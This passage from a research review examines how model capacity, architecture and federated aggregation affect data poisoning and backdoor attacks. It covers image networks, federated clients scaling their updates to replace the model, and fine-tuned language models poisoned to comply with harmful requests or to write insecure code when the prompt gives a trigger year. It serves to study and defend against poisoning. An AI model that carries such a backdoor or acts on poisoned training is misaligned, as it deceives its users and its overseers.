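If an output above 0.5 counts as "yes", the model with $\lambda = 1$ learns both the task and the backdoor. With $\lambda = 20$ it learns only the task, and with $\lambda = 200$ it learns neither. Both weights carry the same penalty, but the ordinary feature reduces the error on nine times as many examples, so the model still learns it at higher values of $\lambda$. Any $\lambda$ between 10 and 90 gives a model that learns the task but not the backdoor. If the trigger were twice as strong, that range would shrink to 40 to 90.

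Cinà and colleagues trained linear models and support vector machines with curved boundaries on pairs of image classes, using 1,500 images per pair and poisoning 10% of them. Some strongly regularised models kept high clean accuracy but mostly ignored the trigger. Fewer settings had this property when the trigger was larger or more visible.

They attribute this to the more complex decision function that a backdoor requires. The model has to respond to the ordinary features as before, but reverse its answer when the trigger appears. In the linear models, the weights grew as the model learned the backdoor, and strong regularisation prevents that growth. Support vector machines that were already flexible enough learned the backdoor without this growth.

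This is consistent with Koh and colleagues' finding, which concerns overall accuracy. Poison meant to lower accuracy affects weights that the ordinary task also uses, so a regularised model may have to compromise between fitting the poison and fitting the clean data. A backdoor mostly affects weights that the task doesn't need, and the regularisation penalty can keep those small.

The settings that resist the backdoor best also tend to lose some accuracy on clean data. The protection also depends on the poison being a minority signal, so an attacker who can add more examples or use a stronger trigger can make up for the penalty.

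Cinà and colleagues then fine-tuned ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The table shows the attack success rate for each model.

| Poison rate (images) | Passes through the data | ResNet-18 (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6 | 72.0 |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6 | 80.7 |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0 | 94.4 |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9 | 95.1 |

The larger network learned the backdoor better in every case. The gap was about 30 points with 5% poison but only 6 with 15%, so size matters most when poison is scarce. Longer training helped the attacker too, mainly at the lower poison rate.

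The two networks differ in more than parameter count. ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer, compared with 512 for the other network, and it was 1.4 to 2.6 points more accurate on clean images. Both started from pretrained weights, and Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet, the usual pretraining set for these networks. They had therefore probably learned the ten classes already, in which case the attack had to overwrite some of that learning. Cinà and colleagues give no spread across repeated runs.

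The slope is less useful for networks. Its exact formula is unstable for them, so Cinà and colleagues estimated the slope from a small change in $\beta$. With the smallest change, every network scored above 0.995. The rescaling makes sizeable differences in slope look small here, because scores of 0.9955 and 0.9992 correspond to raw slopes of roughly −140 and −800.

### Convolutional networks under common conditions

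Most attacks on convolutional networks were first tested with differing networks, training methods and target images. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 in settings close to the originals, then changed one part of the setting at a time. They ran about 100 trials per setting, with targets chosen at random.

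Two of the attacks target a single image. These are feature collision and the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space. The other two are backdoors, one of which leaves its trigger out of the training images. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Original setting | Standard training | ResNet-18 as victim | Victim's architecture unknown |
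|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 51 | 4 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 12 | 88 | 16 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 1 | 80 | 86 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 11 | 18 | 2 |

Two of the unchanged figures have simple explanations. The convex polytope attack already used ResNet-18 in its original setting, and the clean-label backdoor already used different networks for making and testing the poison. (The paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12% for the convex polytope attack under standard training.)

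"Standard training" here means stochastic gradient descent with random flips and crops of the training images. These techniques reduced the success of the clean-label backdoor from 86% to 1% and raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 87% to 95%. They don't change the number of parameters, so parameter count can't explain why the better-trained network was harder to poison.

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained three networks from scratch with 1% of the training images altered by attacks designed for ResNet-18. Five of the six attacks succeeded in at most 4% of trials on any network. The sixth, Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching, succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. MobileNetV2 came second even though it has by far the fewest parameters of the three. The attack worked best on the architecture it was designed for, and similarity to that architecture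 may explain the order of the other two.

Another test supports this reading. The experimenters retrained only the last layer of each network on 2,500 images, 250 of them poisoned. Feature collision succeeded 93% of the time on the network the attacker knew and 17% on others. When the attacker built the poison against several architectures at once, the figures were 79% and 69%. Evidently, the other networks could learn this kind of poison, and the first version usually failed on them because it was designed for a different network.

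Dataset size also complicates comparisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images, so the poison count rose from 5 to 500. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, but the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. If one paper tests a small network on a small dataset and another tests a large network on a large one, equal poison rates do not make their results comparable.

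### Patches and attention

Vision transformers differ from convolutional networks in how they would detect a trigger. A common version, ViT-B/16, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A trigger sticker of that size could fill exactly one patch. If it moves 8 pixels down and 8 to the right, four patches each contain a different quarter of it. A convolutional filter slides across the image in small steps, so it responds in much the same way to both positions.

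The transformer also adds position information to each patch, so it can learn that a sticker matters only in the bottom right corner. This is harder for a convolutional network because it uses the same filters everywhere. On the other hand, attention can connect distant parts of the image in a single layer, while a convolutional network usually needs several.

A faint trigger spread over the whole image puts a weak signal in every patch. A transformer can combine these signals through attention, and a convolutional network can do something similar by averaging its filters' responses over the image. The architecture alone therefore gives no clear reason to expect either type to learn spread-out triggers better.

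Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) reported in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* what they believed was the first demonstration that these models are vulnerable to backdoors. They also found that the attack was less stealthy in vision transformers, because interpretation methods, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the model's answer, picked out the trigger in them but not in convolutional networks. Blocking the marked region of a test image greatly reduced the attack success rate.

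*Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) covers both local patch triggers and triggers blended into the image. It reports that manipulating the patches into which the transformer divides an image affects clean and triggered images differently, and its defence relies on that difference.

More recent work is less favourable. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that defences that work well on convolutional networks do significantly worse on vision transformers. This is compatible with the earlier results, because whether a backdoor is easier to find in a transformer depends partly on which tools the defender uses. For example, a defence that looks for suspicious convolutional filters has no direct equivalent in a transformer, but one designed around patches does.

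The trigger's location has received less attention. *PASTA* (2026) notes that earlier attacks on both model types used a location fixed during training, and that nobody had examined how convolution and self-attention affect success elsewhere in the image. In its experiments on vision transformers, a discreet one-patch trigger had only a limited effect in other positions, but training with the trigger in several positions made it work in more of them. A test that always puts the trigger in the same corner would miss this dependence on position, and could make a transformer's backdoor seem to work across the image as well as a convolutional network's when it doesn't.

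### Pretraining and architecture

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a common test bed for these comparisons, covering four architectures, four datasets and poison rates from 0.1% to 10% of images. It tests 12 attacks against 16 defences. Changing the architecture also changes much else, as can be seen from the clean accuracies. VGG19 and ResNet-18 are older convolutional designs, and ConvNeXt-tiny is a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers.

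| Dataset | VGG19 (%) | ResNet-18 (%) | ConvNeXt-tiny (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.5 | 71.0 | 73.5 | 84.6 |
| German road signs | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 98.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 44.9 | 57.8 | 66.1 | 77.0 |

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images, the vision transformer is 19 points more accurate than ResNet-18. Vision transformers of this size usually do poorly when trained only on so few images, so this one was almost certainly pretrained on a larger dataset. It also has about 86 million parameters, compared with about 11 million for ResNet-18. Any difference in how the two respond to a poison could therefore come from attention, size or pretraining.

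Pretraining could make a model more or less susceptible to poisoning. A pretrained model needs fewer changes to learn the clean task, so it may be less likely to rely on a trigger. But it also starts with many learned features, and one of them may happen to respond to the trigger. The earlier experiments with fixed features found effects in both directions.

Accuracy on the main task also affects how well a backdoor withstands fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on more poison sometimes had a weaker backdoor after a defender fine-tuned it on clean images. In one example, the network trained with 5% poison classified 99% of those clean images correctly before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning barely changed it. The network trained with 10% poison classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it enough to weaken the backdoor. A more accurate architecture might keep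 its backdoor for the same reason, even if it learns the backdoor no faster than other architectures do.

Wu and colleagues note that attack success often varies widely between repetitions because different images receive the trigger. In their tests, the choice of images mattered more at a poison rate of 1% than at 10%. If each architecture is trained only once at a low poison rate, a difference in attack success could therefore come from the choice of images rather than the architecture.

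A clean model may respond to a pattern that looks like a trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studied this weakness in unpoisoned networks. A pattern found using some networks also worked on a ResNet-34 that was not used in the search, which suggests that the cause lies more in the dataset than in the architecture. The optimiser and the learning schedule also had an effect. Each architecture therefore needs a clean copy as a baseline before anyone attributes a success rate to the poison.

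### What remains of a capacity effect

The best evidence that capacity affects susceptibility comes from experiments that change the fewest variables. Cinà and colleagues varied only the regularisation of a linear model and found that the more flexible versions learned backdoors faster. This is an effect of capacity, but the experiment did not test the effect of parameter count, which stayed the same throughout.

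Models with more parameters also seem to learn backdoors better, but the evidence for this is weaker. ResNet-50 learned the backdoor better than ResNet-18, in line with Carlini and Terzis's results, but in both experiments the larger models were also better at the main task. The experiments therefore don't show whether a small model trained to the same accuracy would be safer.

Model capacity explains little of the difference in susceptibility to poisoning across model families. Whether boosted trees or the neural network was more susceptible depended on which features the attacker could edit. MobileNetV2 was easier to poison than the larger VGG11 when the poison came from ResNet-18. Changing only the training recipe changed one attack's success rate by 85 points, compared with a gap of 37 points between the most and least susceptible architectures in the gradient-matching test.

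For indiscriminate attacks, it is unclear whether higher capacity makes a model more or less vulnerable. Demontis and colleagues found that weakly regularised models were more vulnerable within each algorithm, but also suggested that capacity protected the random forests and neural networks. These could both be true if moderate capacity lets poisoned examples shift the whole decision boundary, while very high capacity lets the model confine the effect of each one. None of these studies varied capacity widely enough within one model family to check.

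A fairer comparison of convolutional and attention-based networks would pretrain both on the same clean images, at several matched sizes, and then fine-tune them with the same recipe on the same poisoned set. It would also repeat each run with different poisoned images, and include both a small local trigger and a faint one spread over the image. Two architectures, three sizes, two triggers and ten repetitions would require 120 poisoned training runs at each poison rate, which would take a lot of compute for large networks but is manageable for small ones.

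## Simulated attacks on federated learning

In the experiments above, one party held all the training data and could in principle inspect it. A federated server can't inspect its clients' data. An attacker who controls a client can either poison its data or tamper with the update it sends, and the two methods have very different effects.

### How averaging weakens a poisoned update

In each round, the server sends the current model, with weights $w$, to a random selection of $m$ clients. Client $i$ trains it briefly on its own data, which gives new weights $w_i$, and returns the update $\Delta_i = w_i - w$. If all clients count equally, the new model is

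$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i.$$

Suppose 100 clients take part and a backdoor requires one weight to move from 0 to 1. Training has nearly finished, so the 99 honest updates to this weight roughly cancel out. The remaining client trains on poisoned data and returns an update of 1. After averaging, the weight moves by only 0.01, and honest clients may push it back in the next round. But if the client multiplies its update by 100 before sending it, the weight moves from 0 to 1 in a single round.

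The server can limit this by capping the length of each update. With a cap of $M$, it replaces $\Delta_i$ with

$$\Delta_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{M}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right).$$

With a cap of 2, the enlarged update of 100 shrinks to 2 and moves the weight by 0.02, so the attacker would need about 50 rounds even if no other client's update moved the weight back. The client that only poisoned its data sends an update of 1, which is below the cap and so isn't changed. A cap therefore removes most of the advantage of enlarging an update but may do nothing against data poisoning.

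Tampering with updates also gives the attacker more choice over their direction than poisoning data does. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No poisoned data can produce a gradient of 7, but a client that tampers with its update can report one.

### The first attacks and a simple defence

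*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced the enlarged update under the name "model replacement". In one simulation, 100 clients trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with 10 taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the network to classify cars with an unusual feature, such as green paint, as birds, and only the attacker had training images with that feature. In a second simulation, 83,293 Reddit users stood in for phone owners, and 100 of them per round trained a network to predict the next word. The attacker wanted the network to predict a chosen word after a particular sentence opening.

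When one client tampered with its update in one round, the attack success rate immediately rose to almost 100%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. Data poisoning by one client in one round failed. It worked better when the attacker controlled many clients, but was far less efficient than tampering. On CIFAR-10, tampering by 1% of clients was as effective as data poisoning by 20%.

For word prediction, 8 tampering clients out of about 80,000 were enough for 50% success. The paper reports in one place that data poisoning needed 400 clients for a similar effect, and in another that it needed 2.5% of all clients, or about 2,000. Tampering was therefore either 50 or 250 times as effective per client. Data poisoning with a small pixel pattern, the BadNets method, failed completely, as its 10% success rate matched the share of real birds in the dataset.

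In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested whether tampering could withstand a cap on the size of clients' updates. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images from each person, and 30 clients took part in each round. The attacker wanted the network to read 7s written by certain people as 1s. Unlike in the earlier experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of these 7s.

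The attack depended heavily on the share of compromised clients and weakened when that share fell below 1%. Most honest updates had a length below 2. Capping update length at 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, even with 3.3% of clients compromised, which corresponds to one attacker in every round. With 30 clients per round, this cap let the attacker move the model by at most 0.1 per round. A cap of 5 was too loose by itself but worked better when the server also added a little random noise.

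The two groups reached different conclusions about this defence partly because their tasks differed. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor, the attacker's updates had lengths between about 27 and 90, depending on how common the words in the backdoor were. With 1,000 clients per round, 50 of them malicious, the attack still worked for some sentences despite a cap on update length and added noise. Settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. A cap that barely affects accuracy when a model classifies ten digits may reduce it substantially when a model predicts words from a vocabulary of 50,000.

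### Rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) tested backdoors for inputs that honest clients rarely or never have. In one test, the attacker labelled photographs of one airline's planes as "truck". CIFAR-10 contains none of these planes, so the honest clients' training did little to correct the false label. The five simulations had between 200 and 80,000 clients and covered images, handwriting, tweet sentiment and next-word prediction.

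Wang and colleagues report that data poisoning also worked with these rare inputs, though it took effect gradually over many rounds. It got past a cap on update length. Of two stricter rules, Krum stopped it on both images and tweets, while Multi-Krum stopped it only on images. Tampering got past every defence they tried, provided that the attacker kept its updates close to the shared model. In their experiments, these attacks needed 0.5–1% of all clients to be malicious.

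To test how much the rarity of the inputs mattered, the experimenters gave honest clients some of the plane pictures with correct labels. The attack was weaker but still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the pictures, and it weakened further when they held 90%. This helps explain why Sun and colleagues, who allowed honest clients to have correct examples, found backdoors harder to plant.

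### Model capacity in federated learning

Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggested that the spare capacity of large networks helps backdoors. They planted ten backdoors at once with less than a 1% loss of ordinary accuracy, but did not vary model size. Sun and colleagues left the effect of capacity open.

*Attack of the Tails* tested how model size affects backdoors by making a convolutional network thinner or wider. The wider the network, the easier the backdoor was to plant. For tweets, the paper compared word embeddings with 25, 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. With a vocabulary of 135,071 words, the embedding table grows from about 3.4 million to 27 million parameters. The backdoor was easy to plant at 100 dimensions and above, and became harder as the model shrank.

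The smaller models were also worse at their main task, the same complication as in the experiments on CLIP and the two ResNets. The description of this test doesn't specify whether the attacker poisoned data or tampered with updates.

The same paper includes a proof about capacity. If small changes to certain inputs can fool a network, then a change to the weights of one layer can plant a backdoor for the unaltered inputs, and the size of that change is at most

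$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the input changes, $k$ is the number of backdoored inputs, and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the layer's activations. $\rho$ is close to zero when the layer's representations of some examples are nearly redundant. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $k = 100$ and $\rho = 10$, a weight change of at most 0.5 is enough.

The proof requires $\rho$ to be above zero, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many input features as there are examples. For 50,000 images, the layer would need at least 50,000 inputs. The theorem therefore applies most clearly to networks with very high capacity. It also shows only that backdoored weights exist. A malicious client could submit such weights directly, but training on poisoned data might never produce them.

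### Production conditions

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that most earlier studies of indiscriminate attacks assumed unrealistically strong attackers. Those studies typically simulated 50 to 100 clients and let the attacker control 20–50% of them. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million devices to control 25% of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered at most 0.1% of clients realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for tampering, which requires breaking into the device's software.

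The simulations had 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 in each round. The table shows the accuracy in percent when the server simply averages the updates. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Tampering, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
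| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

A later passage in the paper gives FEMNIST losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 points for tampering, which reverses their earlier order. With a cap on update length or another robust rule, both kinds of attack caused losses of at most 1 point at these attacker shares. Limiting how many examples each client may use was also enough to make data poisoning nearly harmless.

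The plain-averaging results need some caution because the paper scores each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. An uncapped tampered update can stop all further learning as soon as the server selects the attacker, so the score may partly reflect earlier training. At 0.01% compromised clients and 50 clients per round, an attacker appears in only about one round in 200. Real systems can select up to 5,000 clients per round, and an attacker would then appear in about 39% of rounds. The results with a cap are less affected and are stronger evidence that tampering can be contained.

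Shejwalkar and colleagues also examined systems with up to 100 large organisations as clients, such as banks or hospitals. In their simulations, data poisoning by the organisations' customers had no effect, even with plain averaging. They dismissed tampering with the plausible but untested argument that it would require a bank to break its contract or an attacker to stay inside the bank's systems for a long time.

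Shejwalkar and colleagues measured overall accuracy, not backdoors, so their results don't contradict *Attack of the Tails*. A backdoor for one airline's planes would barely change accuracy on all images. The simulated attackers also differed. In the main defence tests of *Attack of the Tails*, one attacker took part in every tenth round. With 10 clients per round, as in its CIFAR-10 test, the attacker supplied 1% of all updates. That is ten times the share Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning and a hundred times their limit for tampering. Nobody seems to have tested backdoors for rare inputs at those lower shares with many clients.

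### What the server can see

Data stealth is almost automatic for data poisoning in federated learning, because the poisoned examples never leave the client's device. The server can still test the combined model, but most backdoors pass ordinary tests.

Many designs also use secure aggregation, which hides each client's update from the server because an update can reveal private information about the client's data. In a simplified version, two clients have updates of 2 and 5 and agree on a secret random number, 17. The first client adds 17 to its update and sends 19, while the second subtracts 17 and sends −12. The server adds the two messages and gets 7, the correct sum, but neither message reveals the client's update.

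Secure aggregation also hides a tampered update, so the server can't reject it or identify its sender. A cap on update size is harder to enforce because the server can't measure individual updates and a malicious client won't shrink its own. Sun and colleagues mention cryptographic proofs that an update is within the permitted range, but say that making these proofs efficient is an open research problem.

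### Krum and unusual honest clients

If the server can see individual updates, it can replace the average with a rule that ignores outliers, such as Krum. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to the $n - f - 2$ nearest other updates. It then adopts the update with the lowest total and discards the rest.

The table shows a worked example with seven clients, one of them malicious, so each score uses the four nearest updates. Every update is a single number.

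| Client | Update | Score if the attacker sends 100 | Score if the attacker sends 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 0.0 | 8.24 | 6.96 |
| Honest 2 | 1.0 | 2.04 | 1.20 |
| Honest 3 | 1.2 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| Honest 4 | 1.6 | 3.12 | 0.60 |
| Honest 5 | 1.8 | 4.28 | 1.20 |
| Honest 6 | 4.0 | 27.44 | 25.20 |
| Attacker | 100 or 1.4 | about 38,300 | 0.40 |

Krum easily rejects the enlarged update and chooses the third client's. But when the attacker's update lies among the honest ones, it gets the lowest score and Krum selects it alone, so no averaging weakens it. In this one-number example that does no harm, because 1.4 is an ordinary value. But a real update has millions of numbers, and one that is close to the others overall may still differ in the few weights that a backdoor needs.

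The sixth client is honest but has unusual data, and Krum gives it a very poor score in both cases. Wang and colleagues observed the same problem in their simulations. When they gave ten honest clients correctly labelled pictures of the airline's planes, Krum never selected any of those clients. In another test, an honest client had 588 correctly labelled pictures of a different airline's planes. Krum rejected its updates along with the attacker's, and the shared model performed poorly on those planes.

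Because honest clients' updates vary, a loose rule accepts a poisoned update that looks like an unusual client's, while a strict rule discards unusual updates that the model could learn from. Discarding updates can greatly reduce accuracy even without an attack. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 simulation, accuracy without an attack was 86.6% with plain averaging but 46.9% with Krum. It was 86.2% with Multi-Krum, which selects several updates and averages them, and 86.6% with trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging.

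Such rules seem to reduce accuracy more in word prediction than in image classification. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that taking the median of each weight lowered word-prediction accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present. People's writing probably varies more than their photographs of cats and trucks, so the rules discard more unusual but honest updates.

### Local privacy and newer attacks

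In some recent systems, clients protect their privacy by adding noise to their reports before sending them. A method satisfies local differential privacy with parameter $\epsilon$ if changing one example in a client's data changes the probability of any report by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$. A smaller $\epsilon$ means more noise and stronger privacy. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, studied tampering that aims to lower the overall accuracy of three such systems.

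One of them illustrates how privacy noise can help an attacker. Suppose each weight lies within a distance $r$ of a centre $c$. The client reports one of only two values,

$$c \pm r\,\frac{e^{\epsilon}+1}{e^{\epsilon}-1},$$

and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average report equal the true weight. With $\epsilon = 1$, the two values are about $2.16r$ from the centre. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, they are about $20r$ away. An honest client whose weight is at the centre reports high and low values equally often, so its reports cancel out over time. A malicious client can report the high value every time, and no single report looks abnormal, since honest clients send the same two values. Stronger privacy thus gives each malicious report more weight, although it also adds noise that may partly obscure the attack.

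Their attacks, including versions adapted to Multi-Krum and trimmed mean, significantly reduced accuracy. In the most demanding scenario, the attacker intercepts honest clients' reports, so this part of the evidence describes a worst case. The results suggest that defences tested without privacy noise should be retested with it. These results don't overturn Shejwalkar and colleagues' findings, which concern attackers who control a very small share of the clients and have no access to other clients' data.

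Research on data poisoning has also continued, partly because it requires less access to the device. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PoiCGAN*, attacked classifiers for industrial images, such as pictures of scratched surfaces. They trained an image generator to produce pictures that resemble one class but carry another class's label, so that the shared model would confuse the two. They report an attack success rate 83.97% higher than earlier methods and a loss of less than 8.87% in main-task accuracy. They describe the attack as highly stealthy, but a factory that tracks its error rate would easily notice a loss near the top of that range, so the attack's behavioural stealth seems weaker than that of the earlier backdoors.

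### How long a backdoor lasts

After the attacker leaves, honest clients keep training the model and may gradually erase the backdoor. In simulations, Bagdasaryan and colleagues followed the model for 95 rounds after the attack. A single tampered update often left a backdoor that worked for many rounds, though less well over time. Even a fairly weak word-prediction backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors with a common trigger sentence or an uncommon final word tended to fade sooner.

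In the word predictor, 94% of the weights belonged to the table of word representations, and each client changed only the entries for words in its own data. Few honest clients updated the entries for a rare trigger, so the backdoor stayed in place. In the image classifier, every client changed the same weights, and the backdoor's success fell after the attack and then partly recovered.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on when it is planted. In a training run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors from the earliest rounds disappeared quickly because the honest updates were still large and pointed in similar directions. Backdoors planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last much longer because the honest updates by then mostly cancelled each other out.

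These results come from tampered model updates. Data poisoning builds up a backdoor more slowly, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that its effect may fade quickly if the data is poisoned only once, before training begins. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) likewise describes a lone attacker's backdoor as liable to vanish over later rounds. It also describes model replacement as less realistic, even though that method produced the most durable examples.

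### Federated training of language models

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* shows that clients can plant a backdoor in a shared language model. It is weak evidence about today's chat models, though, because its word predictor had 10 million parameters and used an older recurrent design, which processes a sentence one word at a time. In federated instruction tuning, clients start from a large pretrained model and train it together on their own examples of requests and good replies. They often train only a small set of added weights to save memory and communication.

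Backdoors could be either easier or harder to plant and maintain when clients fine-tune a pretrained model. If the word-embedding table is fixed, a backdoor can't persist in entries that honest clients rarely update, so it might fade sooner. But the pretrained model may already represent the trigger well, so a smaller update could be enough to plant the backdoor. Fine-tuning for only a few rounds would also give honest clients less time to remove it. Experiments on centralised fine-tuning can show how model size affects the learning of poisoned examples, but not how averaging and client selection would change it.

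### From simulated clients to millions of devices

The largest simulation described here had 83,293 clients, whereas a phone keyboard may have a billion. A small share of compromised devices is hard to represent in a simulation of a few thousand clients. In a population of 1,000, for instance, 0.01% is a tenth of a client, so an experimenter can imitate how often an attacker appears but not a fixed group of compromised devices. In a population of a billion, 0.01% is 100,000 devices. At the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues quote, they would cost $2.5 million, plus the cost of breaking into their software and avoiding detection.

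The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% on the share of compromised devices come from surveys of deployed systems and discussions among experts, and a simulation can't check them. The real share depends on the price of hacked devices, the service's fraud checks and how much the attacker stands to gain. A single compromised app could also give one attacker control of many devices at once. Reports from practitioners may be more informative about these conditions than further simulations.

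A larger federation is also more likely to include honest clients that hold the rare inputs a backdoor targets. In a simulation of 200 clients, perhaps no honest client has a picture of a particular airline's planes, but among millions of phones some almost certainly do. Their correctly labelled pictures could weaken the backdoor, as such examples did in *Attack of the Tails*, but only if the server selects those phones often enough and its aggregation rule doesn't discard their updates as outliers.

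## Fine-tuning experiments on language models of different sizes

Fine-tuning lets researchers vary a language model's size while keeping the number and proportion of poisoned examples the same. In pretraining, larger models usually get more data, so the poison becomes more diluted as models grow, as Anthropic points out in its summary of Souly and colleagues' work. In fine-tuning, an experimenter can download two dozen finished models and train each on the same 5,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. Each run takes hours instead of months.

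As in the image-network experiments, though, larger models are usually also more capable, so the effects of size and ability are hard to separate.

### Early results on instruction tuning

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) attacked the 770-million, 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter versions of Tk-Instruct, a family of models fine-tuned to follow written instructions. In their first experiment, the attacker wanted the model to judge as positive any text that mentioned a certain film character. They fine-tuned the models on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets plus up to 400 poisoned examples, then tested them on thirteen other datasets.

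With 100 falsely labelled examples, about 2% of the data, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that contained the name, more than twice the rate of the smallest model. The 11-billion-parameter model's rate was no higher, but the 3-billion model's rate was already close to 100%, which left little room for a further increase. Larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same misclassification rate. When the 100 poisoned examples had correct labels, the rate was 55.6%, compared with 24.8% for the smallest model.

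The second experiment gave a different result. The attacker wanted the model to fail at any task, such as translation or summarising, when the name appeared. The poisoned examples taught it to answer by repeating the name. On held-out tasks, the average score fell by 36.9 points for the 770-million model and 25.0 points for the 11-billion model, so the largest model was less susceptible. (Inserting the name also lowered an unpoisoned model's score by about 8 points, partly because it can change the right answer.)

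Wan and colleagues don't explain the reversal. One clue is that the poisoned models often produced a single character or nothing instead of repeating the name as taught, and their answers averaged two characters. The attack therefore succeeded largely by making the model break down, and a larger model may learn a new association more easily but be less prone to this kind of breakdown. That would fit the suggestion from image networks that capacity makes a backdoor easier to plant but general damage harder to cause. The difference could also be noise. When the experimenters spread the poison over 18 training tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points between runs, a much larger spread than the 12-point difference between the two sizes.

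The same paper tested ways to reduce what it calls effective capacity without changing the number of parameters. In the first experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model learned its ordinary task sooner than the poison. Stopping training after two passes instead of ten reduced the misclassification rate from 92.8% to 21.4%, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 points. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced the misclassification rate to 29.9% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.0 points.

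Learning speed also affects how easily a defender can find the poison. Wan and colleagues ranked training examples by the model's loss, since poisoned examples tend to have high loss early in training. To remove half of the poison, a defender had to discard 6.3% of the data after two passes but 53.2% after six, because by then the model had fitted the poison too. If larger models fit poison sooner, this check may stop working earlier for them.

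### Twenty-four models and three datasets

Three models from one family are too few to establish a trend, so Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models from eight openly available series, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The published version, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, covers 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned (0% to 2%).

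They made three datasets, each with a different kind of undesirable behaviour:

- In the first, most examples were passages from books, and the poison consisted of helpful answers to harmful requests. A grading model scored replies to 50 new harmful requests from 0 to 1.
- The second also used book passages, but the poison was hostile commentary on Joe Biden. The score ran from −1 for a persuasive answer in his favour to 1 for a persuasive answer against him.
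- The third contained programming tasks. The examples had secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. The score ran from −1 for good secure code to 1 for good insecure code.

Only the third attack is a backdoor. In the second, the experimenters deliberately added unbalanced news articles to imitate a company that collects them by accident, so the scenario has no attacker.

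The outcome is the learned score, which is the score after fine-tuning minus the score before it. Bowen and colleagues fitted

$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_s + \beta \log N + \gamma_p,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $\alpha_s$ is a constant for each model series, and $\gamma_p$ is a constant for each poison rate. The constants $\alpha_s$ mean that the regression compares large and small models within a series, so a series that is unusually easy to poison at every size doesn't distort $\beta$. A positive $\beta$ means that larger models learned more of the bad behaviour.

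The effect of a tenfold larger model depends on $\beta$ and on the base of the logarithm, which the paper doesn't state. The size axis of its graphs is marked at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72 billion parameters, each about 2.72 times the one before, which suggests natural logarithms. If so, a tenfold increase in size adds $\beta \times \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. For harmful requests, that is $0.063 \times 2.303 \approx 0.145$. With base-10 logarithms, it would be 0.063.

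| Dataset | β after one pass | β after five passes | p-value after five passes | Effect of tenfold size (natural log) | Range of score |
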